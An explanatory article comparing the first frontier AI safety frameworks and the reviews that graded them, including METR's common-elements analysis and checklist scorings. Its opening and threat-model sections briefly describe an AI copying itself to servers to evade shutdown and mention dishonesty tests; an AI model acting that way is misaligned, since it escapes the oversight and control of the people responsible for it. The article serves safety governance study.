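# Published comparative reviews and ratings of the first frontier AI safety policies

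## The three frameworks and the first reviews of them

A safety framework is a company's published policy for detecting and managing severe risks from its most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. These are general-purpose systems, such as the language models behind chatbots, whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models available. The first framework, written by Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, covers events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. For example, a model might help terrorists make a biological weapon, or copy itself onto rented servers and evade attempts to shut it down. Companies handle biased or false answers under other policies.

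Three companies published frontier AI safety policies between September 2023 and May 2024: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Outside groups soon started comparing them, and by December 2024 they had produced at least eight reviews, ratings or proposed grading methods.

### How a framework works

Each document centers on a promise that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will have certain protections ready before going further. The level of dangerous ability that triggers the promise is called a capability threshold, for example, when a model could guide a person with basic biology training through making a known pathogen. The protections are called mitigations. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others limit what users can get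 from the model, for instance by refusing or filtering harmful requests.

A company runs evaluations, which are tests for dangerous abilities, to find out whether a model is near a threshold. Since a model grows more capable during training, the company also needs a rule for when to test again. All three companies tied that rule to effective compute. Compute, the amount of calculation used in training, is a rough guide to how capable a model will be, but better algorithms can produce a more capable model with the same compute. Effective compute adjusts for this. Anthropic defined it as roughly the compute a model would have needed without any improvement in training techniques. A developer that doubles both its compute and the efficiency of its methods therefore raises effective compute fourfold.

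In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) divide a typical framework into four parts: identifying risks, assessing them, mitigating them, and governing the process so that the company follows its own rules. They also point out that no universal standard defines an acceptable level of risk. Each developer sets its own level, which is one reason outsiders want to examine it.

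### Why companies began to publish them

The idea for frontier AI safety policies came from ARC Evals, now called METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. According to *Scaling AI Safely*, an early review by the Federation of American Scientists, ARC Evals set out the basic structure of such a policy in a September 2023 blog post and disclosed there that it had helped Anthropic write the first one. METR later became one of the reviewers, so it had a prior connection to the policies it compared.

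Governments also encouraged such policies. In July 2023 Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies had made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 British officials asked developers about their policies for "responsible capability scaling". Several companies, including DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, answered with written statements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for the approach and hoped that all frontier developers would adopt it. The Federation of American Scientists also thought the policies worth encouraging, but cautioned that a developer that looks careful may weaken the case for regulation and that voluntary promises are no substitute for law.

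### The three documents

**Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy** took effect on 19 September 2023. It defines AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covers models that clearly pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are still too unreliable to matter in practice, and Anthropic placed its own Claude 2 there. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over a baseline of search engines and textbooks, or if it shows early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. Each level requires containment measures to be ready before training continues and deployment measures to be ready before anyone uses the model.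 Anthropic committed to pause if these measures lag behind the model's abilities.

**OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*** (2023) followed on 18 December 2023. It tracks four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI rates a model in each category as low, medium, high or critical, both before and after mitigation. It may deploy a model only if the rating after mitigation is medium or below, and may develop it further only if that rating is high or below. The rating before mitigation determines how tightly the company must guard the model's weights. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

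Google DeepMind published its ***Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*** (2024) on 17 May 2024. The framework centres on Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause a particular kind of severe harm. It lists seven, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It also sets out a scale of security measures from 0 to 4 and one of deployment measures from 0 to 3, but leaves for later the decision about which measures go with which capability level. If a model came close to a threshold too early, Google DeepMind would pause development or deployment, or adopt additional protocols such as more precise tests. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024), in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, called the document exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025.

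The three frameworks set different testing intervals. OpenAI committed to testing whenever effective compute more than doubled, Anthropic after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold rise in effective compute, those intervals give six rounds of tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also called for a round after every three months of refinement after training, and OpenAI for one after any major algorithmic breakthrough. A longer interval can still be safe if the tests give enough warning. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold margin in effective compute between its warning threshold and the level of capability that concerned it, so a model just under the threshold at one test could grow fourfold before the next and still be below that level. This works only if Anthropic judges the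 margin correctly, which readers can't verify from the document.

None of these three texts is still in force. METR's index *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic had reached version 3.4 of its RSP in 2026, and Google DeepMind (2025) records a version 3.1 of its framework from April 2026. The first reviews covered the early versions.

### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind's publication, the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI Seoul Summit that sixteen companies had agreed to write frameworks of this kind. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI, Elon Musk's xAI, China's Zhipu AI and the United Arab Emirates' Technology Innovation Institute. Under the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company was to publish a safety framework focused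 on severe risks before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The signatories promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and to describe how they would keep risks below those thresholds. They would not develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could do this. They also promised to assign responsibility inside the company, to be open about how they were carrying out the commitments, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders played in checking them.

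The commitments were voluntary, and a company could define its thresholds by a model's abilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people would use the model. The governments named no examiner and set no minimum standard for passing. Thirteen companies now had to write a framework with only a few examples to learn from, and anyone checking whether the companies had kept their word needed a way to compare sixteen documents that were structured differently. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, said in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) that he expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

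Two groups took up the task within months. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) places passages from the three existing frameworks side by side to add detail to the broad aims agreed in Seoul. Alaga and colleagues at GovAI proposed a way of grading frameworks. They hoped that public grades would start a "race to the top", and that regulators who might one day have to approve frameworks could start practising how to assess them. They also wanted a check on "safety washing", in which a company presents its framework as better than it is.

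### The reviews of 2023 and 2024

Comparisons had started before Seoul. Alaga and colleagues mention a rapid review by Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, who assessed the companies' Bletchley statements against 42 practices recommended by the British government. Anderson-Samways and colleagues assessed Anthropic's RSP against the same guidance. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, sent OpenAI a list of comments, *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which compared the framework with Anthropic's policy.

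Ratings of whole companies were published in the autumn of 2024. On 2 October, *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported SaferAI's scores for six developers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) on 11 December. For the index, an independent panel of experts graded six companies, five of which SaferAI had also rated.

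| Date | Reviewer | Documents and versions | Method | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues | Company statements for the Bletchley summit | Check against 42 practices in British guidance | Checklist |
| Before September 2024 | Anderson-Samways and colleagues | RSP 1.0 | Check against British guidance | Checklist |
| Undated, after December 2023 | Federation of American Scientists | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework (Beta) | Criteria adapted from ARC Evals and the two policies | Written verdict on each criterion |
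| 2024, before September | SaferAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta), set against RSP 1.0 | Point-by-point comparison | List of strengths and ten suggestions |
| 29 August 2024 | METR | RSP 1.0; Preparedness Framework (Beta); Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 | Excerpts sorted under eight shared elements | List, without ranking |
| September 2024 | Alaga and colleagues (GovAI) | None graded; sample grades only | Seven criteria with 21 indicators | Rubric from A to F |
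| 2 October 2024 | SaferAI, as reported by Chow | Risk management at six companies; RSP 1.0 in force | Rating of red-teaming, threat modelling and mitigation | Score from 0 to 5 |
| **15 October 2024** | | **Anthropic replaces RSP 1.0 with a rewritten policy** | | |
| 11 December 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Six companies; rewritten RSP in force | Expert panel, six domains | Letter grades |

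The row in bold matters when comparing the two ratings because Anthropic rewrote its policy in the ten weeks between them, to take account of what it called the lessons of the first year (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2024). The two ratings of Anthropic could therefore differ because the reviewers differed or because the policy had changed.

The number of published policies also grew. The coding company Magic, which was not among the sixteen signatories, published a policy in July 2024. By December 2025, the updated edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered twelve companies.

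### What a review can judge

Reviewers of a safety framework may be judging the content of the text, the soundness of the plan, or the conduct of the company. They can easily shift from judging one to judging another, because a single sentence in a framework can be relevant to all three.

Anthropic's RSP commits the company to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, as anyone can confirm by reading it. Whether this plan tests models often enough depends on how suddenly dangerous abilities appear; SaferAI thought OpenAI's twofold interval safer. Most of the evidence on whether Anthropic followed the plan and tested on time is inside the company.

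Alaga and colleagues divide their rubric in a similar way. Effectiveness covers whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it, and adherence covers whether the company will follow it. They add a third heading, assurance, for whether outsiders can establish either. The three headings correspond roughly to the three outcomes that companies promised in Seoul.

Reviewers have less evidence about whether a framework would work, or whether a company follows it, than about what it says. Two careful readers should agree on whether a framework contains a commitment to pause, but they may well disagree about whether the plan would work because, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, no empirical studies show that the proposed mitigations prevent catastrophes. A reviewer needs access or disclosure to judge a company's conduct. Anthropic promised to publish evaluation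 results where possible, and OpenAI promised audits by independent third parties, but the quarterly reports on Anthropic's implementation of its policy went to its board and to the trust that advises it. Alaga and colleagues therefore suggest audits with access to confidential information and key staff as one way to apply their rubric.

Vague wording makes a company's conduct even harder to judge. Anthropic's threshold for ASL-3 depended on whether a model would "substantially increase" the risk of catastrophic misuse, and the Federation objected that reasonable people could disagree about what that means. If a company decides that an increase is not substantial, an outsider has no firm basis for calling the decision a breach.

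The two company ratings covered more than published safety frameworks. SaferAI also assessed red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and the Future of Life Institute made safety frameworks one of six domains, alongside others such as current harms and governance. Both could therefore grade Meta and xAI, which were not among the four companies that Alaga and colleagues had found with a published framework in September 2024.

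## What METR found the three frameworks had in common

In its August 2024 review, METR presents the three frameworks as examples of policies that contain the main Seoul commitments, and sorts their contents under eight themes. For each theme, it gives a short definition, background with references to research, and quotations from the companies' documents with page numbers.

METR doesn't score or rank the frameworks. It doesn't explain how it chose the themes, or how firm a passage has to be to count as an example of a theme. But it quotes the companies' policies one after another, so readers can judge for themselves how similar they are.

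### The eight elements

| Element | METR's term for it | Main difference among the three companies |
|---|---|---|
| Covered threat models | Thresholds | METR has Anthropic passages for only two of four dangers |
| Model weight security | Outlines of levels | Anthropic names the attackers it must withstand, Google DeepMind lists technical controls, and OpenAI lists steps it might take |
| Deployment mitigations | Outlines | Anthropic requires expert red-teaming, OpenAI caps the remaining risk, and Google DeepMind offers illustrative levels |
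| Halting development and deployment | Commitments | Anthropic would pause, OpenAI applies rating limits, and Google DeepMind could take other steps instead |
| Full capability elicitation | Intentions | Google DeepMind was still working on it |
| Timing of evaluations | Requirements | Tests after a 2-fold, 4-fold or 6-fold rise in effective compute |
| Accountability | Exploratory intentions | OpenAI promised audits, while Google DeepMind was exploring outside involvement |
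| Updates | Intentions | Anthropic set out an approval procedure |

The middle column shows that METR saw some elements as firmer than others. But each term covers all three companies at once, so it can't show whether one company promised what another was only considering.

**Covered threat models.** METR lists four dangers: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, automated AI research, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other servers and earns money to keep running. It quotes all three companies on biological weapons and replication, but only OpenAI and Google DeepMind on cyberattacks and AI research. Anthropic is missing there because, according to its September 2023 policy, it was still planning to work with cybersecurity experts on threat models, and it mentioned autonomous AI research only among its early guesses about ASL-4. Despite the heading,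 METR claims only that each developer gives examples of tests for these dangers, either in its policy or in a model card, the document that describes a newly released model.

Even where all three companies cover a danger, they respond to it at different points. Anthropic applies ASL-3 when a model shows early signs of replication, defined as a 50% success rate on a set of laboratory tasks. OpenAI gives its top rating, critical, to a model that can survive profitably and replicate in the real world. Readers of METR's replication passages could miss this difference because METR includes only OpenAI's low and medium levels there and puts the high and critical levels under AI research.

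All three companies promise stronger protection against theft of model weights as models grow more dangerous, but their descriptions are hard to compare. At ASL-3, Anthropic wants to make theft unlikely for attackers without a state behind them and expensive for states. OpenAI leaves its security team to decide what is enough. Google DeepMind lists controls such as specially hardened workstations. The original table in its *Frontier Safety Framework* also gives rough equivalents on a scale from the research organisation RAND, from about level 3 for the first step above current practice to about level 5 for the last. Anthropic had consulted the researchers behind the same RAND work, so the scale could have served as a common measure. METR cites RAND's report but leaves the equivalents out of its excerpt of the table.

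All three frameworks include deployment mitigations. Anthropic requires experts to red-team every way of offering an ASL-3 model, including letting customers fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). OpenAI sets a ceiling on the risk that remains after mitigation but doesn't specify how to get below it. Google DeepMind calls its options illustrative and describes its highest level, preventing all access to a dangerous ability, as an unsolved research problem. METR adds that such measures work only while the developer keeps control of the weights, so they depend on weight security, which METR lists as a separate element.

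**Full capability elicitation.** Eliciting a capability means bringing out the best performance a model can give. A model trained to refuse questions about pathogens may appear to know little about them until someone finds a way around the refusals. OpenAI committed to testing versions of its models fine-tuned for misuse, with no mitigations in place. Anthropic promised to use elicitation techniques close to its best, and conceded that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

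METR quotes one sentence from Google DeepMind's framework, in which the company says it is working to equip its evaluators with good techniques. That sentence comes from a list of issues for future versions, so it is weak evidence of a shared practice. METR could have made a better case by quoting a footnote where Google DeepMind says a model's capabilities include those it would gain from foreseeable fine-tuning and added tools. The frameworks' apparent similarity therefore depends partly on which passages METR picked.

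METR calls the accountability passages exploratory. All three companies expect to revise their policies as they learn more, but only Anthropic's excerpt sets out a procedure for doing so. Its board must approve changes, and the company must publish them before they take effect. Anthropic could also envisage substantially loosening its policy in an extreme emergency, for instance if a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe through reckless AI development.

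### How often each company would test

The sixth element can be checked with arithmetic. Suppose a company increases effective compute 100-fold over several generations of models and tests them each time effective compute has grown by a factor of *k* since the last test. The number of tests is the largest whole number *n* for which *k* to the power *n* is at most 100, which equals log 100 divided by log *k*, rounded down.

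| Company | Factor *k* | log 100 / log *k* | Tests fall at (multiple of starting level) | Number of tests | Growth since the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2 | 6.6 | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 1.6-fold |
| Anthropic | 4 | 3.3 | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 1.6-fold |
| Google DeepMind | 6 | 2.6 | 6, 36 | 2 | 2.8-fold |

On this measure, OpenAI would test three times as often as Google DeepMind. But the companies may not be using the same unit. Anthropic tracks effective compute through a model's performance, for example its prediction error on a set of test text. Google DeepMind uses a formula that combines model size, data, algorithms and compute, and estimates that a sixfold rise corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. OpenAI did not define effective compute.

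The calendar rules can also lead Anthropic and Google DeepMind to test more often than OpenAI. If the 100-fold rise took two years at a steady pace, and fine-tuning continued throughout, their three-month rules alone would each require eight rounds of testing, while OpenAI's doubling rule would require six. A quarterly rule produces more tests than a doubling rule whenever effective compute grows less than 16-fold a year, since four doublings make 16. The compute triggers matter most when growth is uneven, such as when one large training run produces a big jump within weeks. Anthropic provided for this by also applying its fourfold rule during training.

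METR states that "all three frameworks require evaluations" both after significant increases in effective compute and at regular intervals. This is accurate for Anthropic, which wrote that it "will conduct" both kinds. Google DeepMind wrote only that it was "aiming to" test on this schedule, and its framework was not due to be in operation until early 2025.

In the passage that METR prints, OpenAI promises to test "continually", as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change, but gives no calendar interval. Other parts of OpenAI's document give METR's reading some support. OpenAI assigned its Preparedness team, which runs the tests, to send a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board, and one example scenario mentions regular monthly evaluations. But the recipients could change how often the report came, and the scenario is only an illustration.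 METR would have been safer writing "plan" than "require" for two of the three companies.

The safety margins differ too. Anthropic's sixfold margin is 1.5 times its fourfold interval between tests. Google DeepMind planned tests that would give warning before a model came within a sixfold increase in effective compute of a critical level. Its interval was also sixfold, so a model just outside the warning zone at one test could reach the critical level by the next. This would leave no time to run the tests unless training stopped in the meantime. OpenAI gave no numerical margin and relied on forecasts of when a model would reach a higher rating.

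### What would make each company stop

METR describes the fourth element as commitments to stop deploying a model and, if necessary, halt development when the model has dangerous capabilities before the protections are ready. The three frameworks' clauses differ more than this description suggests, for example in what they would require of a company whose protections are not ready when its model could help someone with an introductory biology course make a known biological weapon.

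Anthropic would presumably find that the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, which makes it an ASL-3 model. It would then have to pause training until its ASL-3 security was in place, and could not deploy the model until it had passed red-teaming. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

OpenAI would rate the same model "high" before mitigation. It could keep developing the model, because the ceiling for development is "high", but could not deploy it until mitigations lowered the rating to "medium". OpenAI promised to have tighter security by the time a model reaches "high", but did not promise to stop training if the security was not ready. It limits development only when a model reaches, or seems likely to reach, "critical", and still allows work that makes the model safer. In its framework, OpenAI calls a pause the "last resort"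 and asks the Safety Advisory Group for measures that disrupt as little as possible.

The model would also match one of Google DeepMind's critical levels, the one for helping amateurs. If early-warning tests showed a model nearing that level, the company would pause deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Its stated aim is that models should not reach a critical level without appropriate security, or be deployed after reaching it without appropriate safeguards. But the framework did not yet assign measures to levels, so an outsider could not tell which security measures or safeguards would be appropriate.

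Google DeepMind's alternative is defensible. The early-warning tests are meant to raise an alarm while a model is still some distance from danger, and a more precise test may show that the alarm was false. Anthropic allowed for the same possibility in a passage that METR does not quote. If a test raises an alarm before the security is ready, Anthropic pauses training and analyses the risk. If it finds that the test was too cautious, it can write a new one, update its policy with the board's approval, and resume. Google DeepMind can add a better test instead of pausing.

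The three companies agree that they should not deploy some models without stronger protections, but they differ on whether to stop training if those protections aren't ready in time. In the biology example, only Anthropic's text clearly requires training to stop.

### METR's own part in the policies

METR helped to create some of the similarity. In later editions, METR states that it introduced the concept of such policies in 2023, but neither the summary nor the introduction of the August 2024 edition mentions this. Anthropic got METR's help with its policy as a whole and consulted METR when developing its replication tests. Google DeepMind thanked METR for its expertise and cited its 2023 blog post on the subject. OpenAI linked to the same post, and the Federation of American Scientists found that OpenAI's framework was similar in structure to the post's outline. The Federation also notes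 that METR had tested Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 before their release.

All three companies had read METR's work or received its advice, so the eight elements their frameworks share show that METR's idea had spread, but not whether it is sound. The overlap would be some evidence that the elements are the right ones if the companies had arrived at them separately.

METR's connections also give it reasons to be tactful. It offers to help companies that are considering a policy, and it has written example drafts, which it labels as illustrations, not recommendations. But few groups knew the documents better, and METR does not claim to be grading them. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, its online index of the published documents, METR says that listing a policy is not an endorsement and that it hopes easy access will lead to more "dialogue, comparison, and critique".

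A list of elements can miss whether a policy's thresholds are too high. *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed OpenAI's document because it had the right parts: tests for dangerous capabilities, decisions tied in advance to the results, and public commitments. A note added later retracted most of the praise because OpenAI had, in the author's view, set its thresholds too high, although the document still had all those parts. For instance, OpenAI could deploy a model rated "medium" for cybersecurity, which covers a model that more than doubles the speed of skilled attackers at key tasks. METR prints that threshold without commenting on whether it is too high.

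Readers can use a list like METR's to see which topics a policy omits, and the excerpts help them compare wording. To judge a policy's quality, they also need to know whether its thresholds are low enough, whether its protections would work, and whether the company would follow its own rules even when doing so put it at a disadvantage.

### The later editions

In its November 2024 version, METR kept the eight elements and the three companies but replaced the Anthropic passages with ones from Anthropic's October 2024 policy. Anthropic now addressed cyberattacks and made automated AI research one of its capability thresholds, which filled a gap. It also weakened some rules, calling for a full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months (previously three) of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In the two-year example above, the calendar rule alone would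 give four rounds of assessment instead of eight.

Anthropic's halting clause also moved closer to Google DeepMind's. If Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place at once, its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance, and Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights if they proved inadequate. It would also pause the training of any new model of similar ability until the required security was in place. METR kept its sentence about what all three frameworks "require", although Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's passages on timing had not changed.

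In March 2025, METR added nine policies, from Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA, bringing the total to twelve. It dropped the sentence about requirements. It also split the halting element in two, making nine elements, because some companies promised to withhold a model from users without promising to stop developing it. For the first time, METR included a table showing which policies contained which elements. It left out similar documents from IBM and Samsung.

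In December 2025, METR covered the same twelve companies, several of which had revised their policies. Below the company passages, it added matching passages from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's Senate Bill 53. The California law requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, so several of METR's elements were no longer purely voluntary for them.

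| Element | Policies, March 2025 | Policies, December 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | 9 | None |
| Model weight security | 11 | 11 | None |
| Deployment mitigations | 11 | 12 | Cohere added |
| Halting deployment | 8 | 9 | xAI added |
| Halting development | 7 | 8 | NVIDIA added |
| Capability elicitation | 7 | 7 | None |
| Timing of evaluations | 9 | 9 | Meta added, xAI removed |
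| Accountability | 10 | 12 | NVIDIA and xAI added |
| Updates | 12 | 12 | None |

Most of the common elements also appeared in the wider sample, but not every policy had all of them. The original three companies have all nine in both editions, as expected, since METR derived the list from their policies. The other nine companies had 57 of a possible 81 elements in March (70%) and 62 in December (77%). By December, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all nine, while Cohere had four. Every company planned to update its policy. The least common elements were eliciting a model's full capabilities and halting development, which are also among the most expensive commitments to keep.

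Most of the increase between the two editions came from METR reading the same documents differently. METR's index records no revision for Cohere, Meta or NVIDIA, yet METR credited them with four more elements in total. It credited NVIDIA with the element on halting development because of half a sentence about having mechanisms to pause when necessary, which it had not counted in March.

METR counted some policies as having an element even when they gave little detail about it. In March it counted xAI's draft as having capability thresholds, although the draft gave placeholders such as "X% (e.g. 15%)" and left the real numbers for a later version. By December xAI had filled in some of the numbers, and METR counted them as conditions for halting deployment. One condition is that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model's statements match the information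 it has learned.

The original three companies' policies had also changed under the same headings. By December, METR's excerpts on timing no longer included OpenAI's twofold trigger or Google DeepMind's sixfold one. OpenAI now tied its assessments to new deployments and large gains in ability, and Google DeepMind tied its own to first releases and meaningful new capabilities. Of the three, only Anthropic kept a multiple, its fourfold rule, so the arithmetic above can no longer be used to compare them. Naver, a newcomer, planned a schedule like Google DeepMind's old one, with tests every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold.

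Google DeepMind's language on halting softened with each edition. In August 2024 the company said it "would" put work on hold or take other steps, and in March 2025 it said its response plan "may" involve a hold. The passages in METR's December edition don't mention a hold and instead give examples of when the company would regard a risk as acceptable. OpenAI's language became firmer on one point: it would halt further development of a model that reached a critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards. But in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. METR's halting passages omit this exception,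 and its table lists both halting elements for OpenAI and Google DeepMind throughout.

Two of these policies have changed again since METR's December edition. Anthropic has restructured its policy, and the main sections now cover recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. Google DeepMind has added a second kind of threshold, the Tracked Capability Level.

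## Reviews that checked the frameworks against a list of requirements

A checklist review compares what a company has written with a list of things a responsible company should do. The reviewer marks each item as met, partly met or absent, and often adds up the marks to score the company as a share of the possible points. Unlike METR's comparison, which described what three companies had in common, a checklist review can find that all of them fall short.

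The method is quick, and readers can see where a company lost points and dispute individual marks. But the results depend heavily on who wrote the list and how the reviewer treats promises too vague to clearly meet or fail a requirement. Of the four reviews covered here, two produced percentages and two gave written judgements.

### The British list

Two of the reviews used the same list, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published on 27 October, five days before the Bletchley summit. It contains 42 practices in nine areas. One area, responsible capability scaling, covers roughly what a safety framework covers. The others are model testing, information sharing, security, vulnerability reporting, labels for AI-generated material, research on risks, misuse prevention, and controls on training data.

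For responsible capability scaling, the government suggested that a company should:

- assess risks thoroughly before developing or deploying a model, and keep monitoring it afterwards;
- set risk thresholds in advance;
- commit in advance to mitigations at each threshold, then assess the risk that remains;
- adapt the mitigations to each stage of development and deployment;
- prepare to pause if a model crosses a threshold before the mitigations are in place;
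- share details of its risk assessments and mitigations with governments and other AI companies;
- set up internal accountability and outside verification.

Each of these practices contains more detailed steps, some of them demanding. For example, a company should define its thresholds through specific, testable observations, so that people with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. The government acknowledged that the science of evaluation was too young for such tests to catch every risk, and companies might also have to weigh other evidence, such as expert forecasts.

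The government called the document a "potential menu", listed the processes in no order of importance, and did not recommend any particular combination. It thought companies were best placed to decide which practices applied to them, and warned that some might turn out to be infeasible or undesirable. A company could therefore leave out a practice for a good reason and still be using the list as intended, but in a checklist review it would lose as many points as a company that had never considered the practice.

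### Six companies against 42 practices

The government had also asked leading AI companies to describe their safety policies, and published their answers on the same day as the list. Four days later, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues published a rapid review of six companies' answers through the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge.

Fifteen people did the scoring, including AI safety researchers, forecasters and specialists in regulation and security. They gave 2 points if a company's answer met a practice, 1 if it might meet it, and 0 if it did not. At least two people independently assigned and checked each score. The maximum was 84 points. The group turned the percentages into grades, with A starting at 90%, B at 80%, C at 70%, D at 60% and E at 50%, and F for anything lower. The points in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

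| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Did well on | Mainly lost points on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Capability scaling | Training data controls and audits |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | Most areas, including internal control of training data | Capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Security | Capability scaling, where it referred to OpenAI's unfinished policy |
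| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | Safety research | Capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Physical security of data centres | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Research on risks | Security of model weights, prevention of misuse |

OpenAI is one point behind Google DeepMind and Microsoft, the difference between "meets" and "maybe meets" on a single practice, so the order of these three companies means little. The other gaps are harder to attribute to one scorer's opinion. Anthropic leads Google DeepMind by six points, or three whole practices, and Meta is 22 points behind OpenAI.

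Meta's low score partly reflects a policy dispute over releasing model weights. Meta had been letting others download its weights, which makes it hard to guard them or to see how people use the models. Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues acknowledged that the debate was emotive and that Meta had taken a strong stance in it. Under their rule, though, a company gets a zero for a missing practice whether it rejects the practice on principle or neglects it.

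All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, which the reviewers thought might mean the government had worded it too broadly. None met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess their training data, or that of preparing to withdraw a model rapidly in a worst-case misuse scenario. Such items affect every company's total equally, so they can't help a reader choose between companies, but they do show where the whole industry is weak or where the list needs better wording.

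The reviewers invited criticism and published their spreadsheet, so that readers could change a score and see what happened to the total.

### Why these scores rate statements and not frameworks

In October 2023 only Anthropic had published a safety framework. Google DeepMind had told the government that it was still preparing its risk management for future generations of models, and it lost points for having no policy yet. Google DeepMind's 75% score rates a statement on nine subjects, written at the government's request, so it does not measure the quality of the *Frontier Safety Framework* that followed.

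Capability scaling also accounted for only seven of the 42 practices, or 14 of the 84 points. A company without any framework could have scored 70 points (83%), more than Anthropic did, by doing everything in the other eight areas. Google DeepMind lost 21 points, so it must have lost at least seven outside capability scaling.

The scores also depend on how well each company described what it does. The reviewers thought Anthropic had misread the part about training data as a question only about users' data, so it had not explained how it collects and audits its datasets. Amazon's answer was short and did not mention model cards. Either company might do more or less than it wrote down.

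Vague answers do well under this scoring rule. A company whose answers were so unclear that the scorers could only mark "maybe" would get one point for every practice, or 50%, and finish ahead of Meta. Scorers give the same middle mark to a company that promises half of a practice and one whose promise nobody can interpret.

A percentage of this kind also can't show whether a company's plans are good enough. MIRI, a research non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, commented on the same statements in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). It found none of the policies close to adequate, although it thought some were importantly better than others. This is compatible with Anthropic's score of 82%, because a company can follow most of a list and still lack the few things that would prevent a disaster.

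### Choosing the practices that matter most

A review can deal with requirements of unequal importance by dropping the less important ones. Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), at the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, did this in *Responsible Scaling*. The paper covers only Anthropic's RSP and uses only the part of the British guidance that deals with capability scaling, in which they counted 27 detailed steps.

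Four of the institute's researchers each picked six steps they considered essential, meaning that a policy without them would not significantly reduce catastrophic risk. After discussing their disagreements, they kept the eight steps that at least two of them considered essential. They treated the two about thresholds as one, which left seven. They wrote a judgement on each and gave no scores. The list depends on the opinions of four colleagues, but they explain each choice, so readers can disagree with it.

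| Practice | What Anthropic's policy offered | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Rigorous risk assessment | Tests of current abilities combined with forecasts of future ones | Tests may underestimate what a model can do |
| Monitoring during development and after deployment | Regular tests during training | After deployment, apparently only automated detection of misuse and theft |
| Clear risk thresholds | Safety levels tied to capabilities | Vague, probably too high, and not broken down enough by type of risk |
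| No progress without mitigations | Targets for reducing risk as well as procedures to follow | Readers can't judge whether the measures suffice without knowing the level of risk |
| Telling governments when a model crosses a threshold | Consultation before loosening the policy in an extreme emergency | No commitment to report in other cases |
| Preparing to pause | A promise to plan for a pause | Could add arrangements with customers and other companies |
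| Outside verification | External audits at ASL-4 | No outside check of test results at ASL-3 |
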